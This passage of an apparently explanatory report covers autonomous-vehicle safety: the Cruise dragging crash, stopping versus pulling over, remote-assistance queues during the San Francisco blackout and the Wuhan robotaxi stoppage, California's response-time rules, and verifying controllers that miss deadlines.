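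The dragging was much easier to prevent. The car waited only 0.05 s between stopping and moving off, which was too short for anyone to check what had happened. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should not have moved without at least an override from remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same point, and adds that a safety driver on board could also have prevented the dragging. If the car relies on a remote override, it must stay still when no answer comes. If it moved off after a timeout, a lost connection could cause the same injury.

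The car stopped because its monitoring detected that the wheels were not turning as they should, not because it had recognised the woman. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 30 m (100 feet). He also points out that the "immediate stop" took three seconds, because the degraded state made the car slow down gradually. This prolonged the dragging, though a gradual stop makes sense when the fault is in a sensor and traffic is close behind.

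A minimal-risk manoeuvre is thus itself a driving task. Cruise's car had to identify what it had hit and where the lane ended, and it got both wrong. The task is harder than normal driving because a car usually begins it after something has gone wrong, which may include a failure to detect its surroundings correctly.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that after some collisions a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

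### Does a stop in a traffic lane count as safe?

SAE, an international body of vehicle engineers, publishes the most widely used definitions in this field. Its definition of the minimal risk condition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that this risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. A car stopped on a level crossing could satisfy the wording even though a train might hit it.

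The draft UN reporting rules had the same gap. One item requires manufacturers to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, noted that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. Conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre don't require a report under this item either. If a car stops just past a blind bend and another driver barely avoids it, the manoeuvre counts as a success, and the regulator may never hear of the near miss.

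Another proposal from the same month, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), was stricter about what a car should attempt. It said that when cars leave the conditions they were designed for, they must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user. This corrected a suggestion that cars without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) reports that the UN's experts then recommended leaving out the explanation of how the two kinds of car differ, because they had not fully explored the question. Cars may therefore be required to aim for a safe location without anyone being required to report when they fail to reach one.

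In a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith proposes distinguishing the condition a car can attain from the condition people should expect of it. The attainable condition depends on everything that has failed, including the automated driving system, while the expected condition depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. In that case, the car should stop in its lane, and the manufacturer should count this as a failure.

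Smith mainly argues that without this distinction the definition becomes circular. SAE's level 3 covers systems that need a human to take over, and level 4 covers systems that reach a minimal risk condition on their own. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, then any car that reliably stops somewhere is level 4, and no car is left in level 3. His proposal also prevents a manufacturer from lowering the standard by leaving out a backup power supply. He concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

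The argument for stopping in the lane by default is that it requires little of a car whose sensors or software may be unreliable. The car has to control its motion for only a few seconds, and any error does less damage as the car slows. Engineers can also test a straight or in-lane stop much more thoroughly than a pull-over, which depends on how other drivers react. The argument is even stronger after a collision, because someone may be under or beside the car.

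Against this, a stopped car is dangerous to everyone behind it. Exponent's report gives typical human reaction times of up to 1.5 s for an obvious hazard straight ahead and 2 to 3 s for an unexpected one at night. With braking at 6 m/s², an approaching driver needs these distances to stop:

| Speed | Reaction in 1.5 s | Reaction in 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 37 m | 58 m |
| 100 km/h | 106 m | 148 m |

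Drivers can usually see a stopped car in time to avoid it on a city street with a clear view, but they may not on a fast road at night or where a bend limits the view to 100 m. Pulling over might take 17 s, but a car that stops in its lane may stay there much longer, until staff arrive to collect it, and each vehicle that comes up behind could hit it. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, and if many cars stop at once, they can block a whole district.

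The disagreement is partly about two different decisions, how to design the car and what the car should do after a failure. Engineers can design the car with enough spare sensors, computing and power to reach the shoulder after any single failure, and the distances above are a good reason to require this on fast roads. Once a failure has happened, the car should keep moving only if it can check that its path is clear, and otherwise stop where it is. Smith's distinction allows for both, because it holds the manufacturer to the higher standard without requiring a car to drive when it can't sense its path.

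The UN rules also require cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. Such a driver would normally pull over if the car still worked and the shoulder was clear. Exponent observed that an alert driver would not have driven on after hitting something without finding out what it was.

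## Handling many vehicles that wait for help at once

Hundreds of driverless taxis can end up stopped in the road on the same evening, even if stopping was reasonable for each car. This can happen because all the cars in a fleet request help from the same small group of people when their software is uncertain what to do.

### A human queue in the control loop

These people provide remote assistance, meaning they advise the car or confirm its plan while it keeps driving itself. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described the process in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The car sends a question, and software assigns it to an available agent with the right certification. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to the pool. Waymo says answers take "a matter of seconds"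 on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

Little of that time comes from the network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 ms across the industry and warned that advice could be out of date when it reaches the car. But an agent needs seconds to look at the scene, and when many cars need help at once, a car may wait minutes for an agent, with no upper limit unless the designers set one.

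### When requests outrun answers

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and 70 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together, the agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each vehicle drives for ten minutes between requests, and each answer takes half a minute. Each vehicle therefore makes one request every 10.5 minutes, and the fleet makes about 95 a minute. On average, 48 agents are busy, and vehicles rarely have to wait for one.

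Now suppose a blackout cuts the driving time between requests to two minutes. If the agents could keep up, each vehicle would make a request every 2.5 minutes and the fleet would make 400 a minute, almost three times the 140 that the agents can handle. Instead, a queue grows until the vehicles still moving make only 140 requests a minute. Each drives for two minutes per request, so 140 × 2 = 280 vehicles are moving at that point.

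The other 720 are stationary, 70 of them with an agent and 650 in the queue. A vehicle therefore waits 650/140 = 4.6 minutes for an agent and another half a minute for the answer, or about five minutes in all. In general, once the agents can't keep up, the number of stationary vehicles is

$$N - \frac{c}{S}\,Z$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles, $c$ the number of agents, $S$ the time per request and $Z$ the driving time between requests. In the example, the agents fall behind when $Z$ drops below 6.6 minutes. A drop from ten minutes to seven would cause only short waits, so the company would get little warning before the queue started to grow.

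The example is simplified. Real requests arrive irregularly, so queues form a little earlier. Stationary vehicles also block the ones behind them, which may then ask for help too. Outsiders can't calculate the danger for a real fleet without knowing how often its cars ask for help, and all seven companies in the senator's investigation refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

### The San Francisco blackout

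On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

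The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the state's utilities commission and from the city transport agency's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
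| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance is on call, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area around another fire |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a fire crew's route |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
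| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff ask when a team will come for the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transport at least seven times, once delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to their depots through the same dark junctions.

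Emergency staff also had to wait. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. So the people who knew which cars were blocking an emergency crew couldn't get through quickly. The mayor ended up texting locations to Waymo's co-chief executive, the San Francisco Chronicle reported (republished as Mass Transit's *CA*, 2026).

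Waymo's hotline had already failed before the blackout, which the company called a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

Experts initially thought the cars might have lost contact with the agents because the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's explanation is more specific and fits the timing of the surge, but outsiders would need its logs to rule out connection problems. The cause matters because extra agents can shorten a queue but can't help a car that has no connection.

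### Vehicles or stoppages?

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 pm, when 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area, an average of nearly two stoppages per vehicle. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stoppages, not vehicles. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city, according to Axios.

The state counts a stoppage only if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help, so these stoppages add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo cautions that they did not all happen at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. It also says that it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case.

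In over 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which the county authority puts at 63 or more, Waymo's staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way. Manual retrieval creates another, much slower queue. Ten crews that each needed 30 minutes per car would take more than three hours to clear 63 cars.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved cars themselves, while the city documented at least four. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this count too low because staff put emergency work before record-keeping, but says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

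### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dead signals surge, so it can respond sooner than it did in December, when it suspended service 55 minutes after the surge. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact an agent at a dark signal, a Waymo manager told the city, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. For large events, it promised an always-open line of communication, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

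Marking the region should prevent another backlog of the same kind, because it removes the requests that caused the first one. But an earthquake could put rubble on the roads and close streets, and the cars would then request help for different reasons. The message about the blackout also has to reach the cars, which may be impossible if the mobile network has failed.

At first, Waymo refused to say how many stoppages there had been. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer argued in January that the number was a trade secret because anyone who combined it with a map of dark traffic signals could learn how Waymo used its fleet. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

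The county authority adds that Waymo would not give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles. But two weeks earlier, Waymo had published that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. To understand the blackout, it would be more useful to know how many agents were on duty that evening and how many of them were certified to answer these requests.

### The Wuhan stoppage

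On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Local media said some were stuck for nearly two hours.

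*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives one passenger's account of being in a car that stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and about half an hour passed before an automated message in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency-call system responded. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some stationary cars.

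The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. In August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, attributed the stoppage to a cloud system failure but cited no official source.

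If the link to the servers did fail, the design of the cars' timeouts could explain why so many stopped. If every car stops when the server's heartbeat is missing, one server fault stops the whole fleet within a single timeout. It would be safer for the onboard software to move each car out of the traffic lane before stopping. The car on the ring road could evidently still move, but one passenger's account isn't enough to tell whether the others could.

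Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. It had resumed in three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技. China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after the incidents. It had restored the authorisation by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### Empty batteries on the Fourth of July

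Many cars can also get stuck at once without a fault in their software or connection. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars apparently ran out of charge in gridlock and stopped in the road. Waymo staff and local authorities, particularly the fire department, needed several hours to clear them, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The number of cars is unclear.

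An agent's advice can't move a car with an empty battery, so the company has to act earlier. It could require each car to keep enough charge to wait through a long traffic jam and then drive to a safe parking place, and send the car away from the crowd before its charge falls below that level. As with braking distance, the reserve has to allow for the worst conditions, since the car uses energy even while it stands in traffic.

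### Acting without an answer

Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation even when they could confidently proceed. If nobody answers within a set time, the car could go ahead on its own. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting the cars drive without this extra check could have resolved the traffic jams.

Suppose each vehicle in the invented blackout waits at most one minute for an agent. The number of stationary vehicles would fall from 720 to about 380, with 310 in the queue and 70 connected to an agent. But about 170 vehicles a minute would cross without an answer. If the software systematically misjudged dark junctions, many of them would make the same mistake.

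Human agents can also give wrong answers. According to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Waiting for an agent's confirmation is therefore not always safer, particularly if agents are hurrying through a long queue.

What a car should do by default while it waits depends on what it is asking. A car that can see that a dark junction is clear may reasonably go after a short wait. One that may have hit a pedestrian, as in the Cruise crash, has to stay still until someone answers. In cases between these, the car could use a minimal-risk manoeuvre to get out of traffic while it waits. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars are often designed to do this when they can't reach an agent in time. This works only if the car starts early enough, because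 it may not have room to pull over once traffic has closed in.

### Ranking requests by danger

If agents answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance waits as long as one on an empty side street. Suppose the agents in the example took urgent requests first, and these made up one answer in 20. An agent becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so an urgent request would wait almost no time instead of 4.6 minutes. The other vehicles would wait only slightly longer.

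But the car may not detect that its request is urgent. In San Francisco, the dispatchers had that information but were on hold. A ranking system therefore needs to combine the cars' requests with reports from emergency services, and the hotline needs staff who aren't reassigned to the general queue. Waymo reserves complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions, for a specially trained team in the United States. The queue for that team can be long even when other agents are free.

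A quick answer helps only if the agent can get the car to move. Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), so they may not have to wait for a field crew. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Remote driving needs a reliable connection and occupies an agent for longer than a simple confirmation, so it is better for moving a few cars that are blocking emergency crews than for moving hundreds.

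### Matching the fleet to its support staff

With two minutes between requests, the 70 agents in the example could support 350 vehicles without the queue growing. Of these, 280 would be moving at any time, the same number as with 1,000 vehicles. The extra 650 vehicles would only lengthen the queue. A company that takes cars off the road early in a blackout may therefore lose little useful service.

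The company could also add staff, but it would need 200 agents to support all 1,000 vehicles, almost three times as many as before. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles (Human Progress, 2026), which would mean 333 agents for this fleet, but it has since loosened the requirement. Such a ratio leaves most agents idle on normal days, so a reserve of trained staff who can start within minutes would be cheaper, provided they can reach their workstations in an emergency.

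Waymo argues that the number of agents needn't grow in proportion to mileage because better software makes fewer requests per mile. This is reasonable for ordinary days, but adding vehicles without adding agents can make a blackout worse. Suppose software improvements double the normal driving time between requests to 20 minutes, and the company doubles its fleet to 2,000 vehicles but keeps the same 70 agents. The agents would still keep up on a normal day. If a blackout then cut the driving time between requests to two minutes, 1,720 vehicles would be stationary and each would wait over 12 minutes. Staffing therefore has to account for the rate of requests in an emergency as well as the average rate.

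Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want robotaxi operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants regulators to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

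### Avoiding a shared dependency

Backup operations help only if they keep working through the event that disables the main ones. Waymo has remote-assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, so a local power cut need not stop all of them. But all four depend on the cars' mobile connections, and a surge of requests can overwhelm their combined staff. The blackout in San Francisco also cut power at Waymo's facilities, and the company began returning cars to its depot at about 3 pm, two hours before the surge in requests.

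A second mobile network would protect against a fault at one operator, but both networks could lose power in the same blackout. The car must therefore be able to leave the traffic lane using only its onboard sensors, computers and stored maps. First responders also need a way to move it without calling the company, in case the hotline has also failed.

### California's response times

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement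 requirements* (2026), the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July. That was three days before the cars with empty batteries blocked the streets.

The 30-second limit addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline, but it would probably have helped the ambulance less, because a prompt answer would not have moved the car. City staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 pm, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when a team would arrive. The rules also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, so the crew might have been able to move the car themselves. But that takes them away from emergency work, and Waymo and the city agree that the city already relies too much on first responders for this.

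The two-minute limit could have helped at the second fire. The city sent its first warning at 5:32 pm, so Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5:34, nine minutes before the dispatcher called about the blocked route. But the time limit applies to the company's instruction. The California DMV changed its draft to match state law, which requires a company to "issue direction" to its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Cars already inside must leave, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't. However, a car stuck in gridlock can't leave, and if the connection has failed, as it may have in Wuhan, the instruction may never arrive.

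Neither time limit covers requests from the cars. A company could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited five minutes for an agent. The rules set training and qualification standards for remote staff, and companies must report immobilised vehicles, so regulators should be able to see how often this happens. The rule that comes closest to addressing the queue lets the DMV limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. This would work best if the DMV set the limit before an emergency, based on how many cars the company can support when they all need help at once.

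In its filing, San Francisco's SFMTA asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises, on the road if necessary. Such an exercise should overload the agents and cut some of the cars' connections at the same time, since an earthquake could do both.

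## Proving and testing safety when deadlines are missed

Traditional safety proofs for control systems start by showing that the system never misses a deadline. This first step usually fails for a large neural network, because nobody can put a limit on its running time that is both reliable and short enough to be useful. Engineers can instead accept that the controller will sometimes be late, state which patterns of missed deadlines can occur, and prove that the system stays safe under all of them.

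### Which misses are harmless

A miss rate doesn't show how the misses are spread over time. A controller that meets 75% of its deadlines could miss every fourth one, or it could meet 3,000 in a row and then miss 1,000, which at 20 cycles a second means 50 s without a new command. Weakly hard constraints limit the misses within a short stretch of cycles. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses two forms. One requires a task to meet at least $m$ deadlines in every $k$ consecutive cycles, and the other forbids more than $m$ misses in a row.

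Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor with a wall 1.5 m to each side of the centre line, and it has drifted 1 m off that line. In each cycle with a new command, its distance from the line halves. In each cycle without one, the distance grows by a factor of 1.2. After $n$ misses and one success, the distance has changed by a factor of $0.5 \times 1.2^n$:

| Misses in a row | Distance after the last miss | Distance after the next command |
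|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 1.44 m | 0.72 m |
| 3 | 1.73 m | 0.86 m |
| 4 | 2.07 m | 1.04 m |

The distance still shrinks from round to round with three misses before each success, but it grows with four. The system could therefore be proved stable under the rule "at least one success in every four cycles", which allows three misses in a row. But the third miss would put the robot 1.73 m from the line, and the wall is at 1.5 m, so at most two misses in a row are safe. A stable system can be unsafe because stability means only that the error eventually dies away. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes stability a liveness property.

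The number of deadlines the robot can safely miss also depends on where it is when the misses begin. At 0.8 m from the line, it can miss up to three, which take it to 1.38 m. At 1.3 m it can't safely miss any, since a single miss takes it to 1.56 m. A late command does far more harm during a large correction than in steady driving.

Real control loops have several variables that affect one another, so one may grow while another shrinks. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues, 2019) reduces such a loop to a one-dimensional description, like the robot's distance from the line. This description is cautious but simple enough for software to calculate the worst possible state while the machine is running, and to adapt before that state becomes dangerous.

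### What the motors do during a miss

The robot in the example receives no correction during a miss. Many systems repeat the last command instead, which in this example would leave the robot closer to the line after one miss but farther from it after two or three. To halve the distance, the controller has to command a correction of 0.7 m for each metre the robot is from the line, since 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Starting from 1 m, one success brings the robot to 0.5 m. If three misses follow and the robot applies no correction, it drifts to 0.60, 0.72 and 0.86 m. If it repeats the 0.7 m correction, it crosses the line to 0.10 m on the other side, then goes on to 0.82 m and 1.68 m, which is beyond the opposite wall.

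When a computation misses its deadline, the software can abandon it and start again with new data, or let it finish and skip the next cycle, which produces a command based on an old observation. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) includes this choice in its constraint on missed deadlines. That seems right, because the same pattern of misses can be harmless with one strategy and harmful with another.

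Xu and colleagues compared the strategies on models of an electrical circuit, electric steering, an aircraft's pitch control and a one-tenth-scale racing car. Abandoning the late computation always gave the lowest limit on how far the system could stray. Repeating the last command usually did better than sending none, but for the steering system sending none was slightly better. A robot working through an action chunk has a different stored action for each cycle, so neither option describes it and engineers have to analyse it separately.

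### How far the machine can stray

Xu and colleagues measure the harm from missed deadlines as a deviation, the largest distance at any cycle between the machine's path and the path it would have followed without misses:

$$\text{Dev} = \max_{0 \le k \le H} d\left(x_k,\; x_k^{\text{ideal}}\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is the machine's state in cycle $k$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $H$ is the number of cycles considered. The machine is safe if the deviation stays within a set margin for every permitted pattern of missed deadlines.

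A finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, can represent the permitted patterns of missed and met deadlines. If the rule is "at most three misses in a row", the diagram has four states, for zero, one, two and three misses since the last success. A miss leads to the next state, and a success leads back to the first. The last state has no arrow for a further miss. Each arrow has a matrix for calculating how the machine moves in that cycle, so any route through the diagram gives the machine's path for one pattern.

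Nobody can check every pattern of met and missed deadlines, because 100 cycles allow up to $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$. The methods instead calculate a region that is certain to contain every state the machine could have reached, and measure how far that region extends from the ideal path. If the region is much larger than it needs to be, the method will reject safe systems.

The simplest method ignores the diagram and allows any matrix in any cycle. In tests with up to three misses in a row, it found a limit only for the circuit, and only with one way of handling misses. A second method keeps a separate region for each state in the diagram but simplifies the regions' shapes every cycle. It also worked only for the circuit. The most successful method follows every pattern exactly for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles, then simplifies the regions and starts the next stretch. It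 found limits for all four systems, though some settings took more than an hour.

The racing car should receive a steering command every 20 ms, and Xu and colleagues set a margin of 0.01, in the model's units, for its deviation. The calculated upper limit on the deviation was 0.0070 with at most one missed deadline in a row and 0.0169 with at most two. The car was stable in both cases. The second result can't be used to certify the car, although the car might still stay within its margin because the method overestimates the deviation.

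The method is practical for long runs. For the circuit, going from 100 to 1,000 cycles raised the calculation time from about 0.1 s to 1.1 s. Longer exact stretches are a problem, because each additional cycle can double the number of patterns. The four systems also had only two or three variables each, whereas a robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 (a position and a speed for each joint).

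### Sampling patterns instead of enclosing them

A statistical method avoids much of the overestimation. It draws a few permitted patterns at random and takes their largest deviation as a first guess. It then tests many more patterns and raises the guess whenever a deviation exceeds it. In a small example from Xu and colleagues, the first guess was 0.048 and a counterexample raised it to 0.316, the true maximum. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, an earlier paper by Ghosh, Hobbs and other members of the same group, also took a statistical approach.

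Xu and colleagues used the statistical method to schedule five vehicle controllers on a processor that could run only two of them every 20 ms, so at least three had to miss their turn in every cycle. The method took 13.5 s to find a schedule that it rated as safe for all five. The older method ran for 748 s and found none. With a more exact setting it succeeded, but took 5,328 s, 394 times as long as the statistical method. The first attempt failed partly because the older method calculated a possible deviation of 1.04 for the car's suspension, above the safety margin of 0.8. The statistical estimate was 0.34, and the deviation under the chosen schedule was 0.13.

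The results also suggest that the number of misses close together matters more than the miss rate. For the racing car, the estimate was the same whether the rule allowed one miss in every two cycles or one in every six. It rose from 0.179 with one miss per window to 0.364 with two, 0.557 with three (just inside the margin of 0.56) and 0.75 with four. Part of the reason may be that each run began with the car off course, when the first few corrections matter most.

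The statistical test is fast, but with the settings used it supports only the claim that at least 99% of patterns stay within the limit, so a rare pattern may exceed it. This hardly matters for a planned schedule, because it contains exactly one pattern and the software can calculate that pattern's deviation exactly before anyone uses the schedule. But a neural network that runs late at unpredictable moments has no fixed pattern to check, and the remaining 1% may include the dangerous ones.

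### Making sure the constraint holds

These calculations assume that the machine meets its weakly hard constraint. Suppose a controller runs 20 cycles a second and is late in one cycle out of 1,000. If the delays are independent, it misses three deadlines in a row about once in 19 months. If each late cycle has a 30% chance of making the next one late, three misses in a row happen about every 13 minutes. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer who knows only that rate can't tell them apart.

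A watchdog and a fallback controller can enforce the limit instead. For the corridor robot, they must ensure that a command takes effect by the third cycle after the last success. At 20 cycles a second, that leaves 150 ms to detect the stall, switch over and compute the fallback's command. The proof then depends on the timing of these much simpler parts, not on the neural network's.

### What is lost with a neural network

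The controllers in these studies are linear, meaning that each command is a fixed multiple of the machine's state. One matrix can therefore describe every cycle with a new command, and another every cycle without one. In a neural network, that multiple changes from state to state, so no single matrix describes it. A verification tool has to pass the whole region of possible states through the network in every cycle, and it usually overestimates the region slightly each time.

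Xu and colleagues use neural networks only to estimate the machine's position for a linear controller, and their calculation adds a limited error to each estimate. Even in this restricted role, networks that judged distances from camera images with relative errors of 21 to 43% made the regions very large, and in some cases the calculated paths diverged. Xu and colleagues then considered it less meaningful to call individual results safe or unsafe. An error rate measured on test images is also a weak basis for a proof, since the error on a new image may be larger.

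Tools for verifying neural-network controllers have usually assumed that the network runs at a fixed rate. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) instead assumes that the network responds continuously, and verifies two safety properties of an image-based controller. Neither assumption holds in real systems, where small timing errors make the rate fluctuate. The paper leaves variable rates to future work.

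*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for controlling machines whose behaviour is only roughly known, using neural networks that act after a delay. A guarantee that holds for any delay would be valuable when latency has no known limit, but it is possible only for a machine that would stay safe with an extremely long delay, such as one that settles by itself. The corridor robot drifts outwards without commands, so no method could give it such a guarantee.

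A VLA model with billions of parameters is far too large for any of these methods. The most useful proof is one like that of the Simplex architecture, which assumes nothing about the model's outputs or timing. Engineers still need tests to find out how often the fallback has to take over and whether the real components behave as the proof assumes.

### Injecting delays and stalls

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and measure the response. They need to do this at every stage between the sensors and the motors, because a safeguard that catches a delay in one place may miss it in another:

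| Stage | Faults to inject | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Freeze the image, first with its old timestamp and then with new ones | The software notices both and stops trusting the image |
| Network | Delay messages, drop one, drop several in a row, change their order | The machine ignores old commands and tolerates only the permitted gaps |
| Inference | Add a fixed delay, then jitter, then hang the model | The fallback takes over once the permitted misses have run out |
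| Command output | Hold back a command that has already passed its checks | The last check before the motors rejects it |
| Protection | Hang the fallback while the main controller still works | The machine stops while it still can |

Jitter and drift need separate tests. *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* (2026) defines jitter as an error relative to a fixed timetable, so that cycle $i$ begins at

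$$t_i = p\,i + \varphi + j_i$$

where $p$ is the period, $\varphi$ the starting time and $j_i$ the error in that cycle. With drift, each cycle is timed from the one before, and the errors add up. If every cycle adds an error of 1 ms, the hundredth is 1 ms late with jitter and 100 ms late with drift. Drift between a camera's clock and a computer's clock would slowly make every check of an image's age wrong, and a short test with jitter alone wouldn't reveal it.

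The way testers stop a program also affects how easily other programs can detect the failure. If they kill it, the operating system normally closes its network connections, and the programs at the other end detect this almost immediately. If they freeze it, the connections stay open and the other programs just stop receiving messages. If they hang only the part that runs the model, the rest of the program may keep sending heartbeats. Killing programs therefore tests only the easiest case. Testers should also let a frozen program resume, to check that its old command can't reach the motors while the fallback is in control.

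A stall may be dangerous only if it begins at a particular moment. Suppose it causes a collision only if it begins within a particular 50 ms window of a 10 s manoeuvre. If testers start the stall at random times, they need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of hitting that window at least once. If they instead start it 50 ms later in each run, they can cover the entire manoeuvre in 200 runs.

The watchdog and the fallback can pass separate tests but still fail when they work together. In the braking example, the watchdog has 250 ms to detect the stall and the fallback has 100 ms to take over. Suppose the fallback takes over within 100 ms on an idle computer but needs 300 ms when the hung model is still occupying the processor. The brakes then respond 200 ms late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h. Testers must therefore use the vehicle's own computer with all its usual software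 running, and measure the time from the start of the stall until the brakes take hold.

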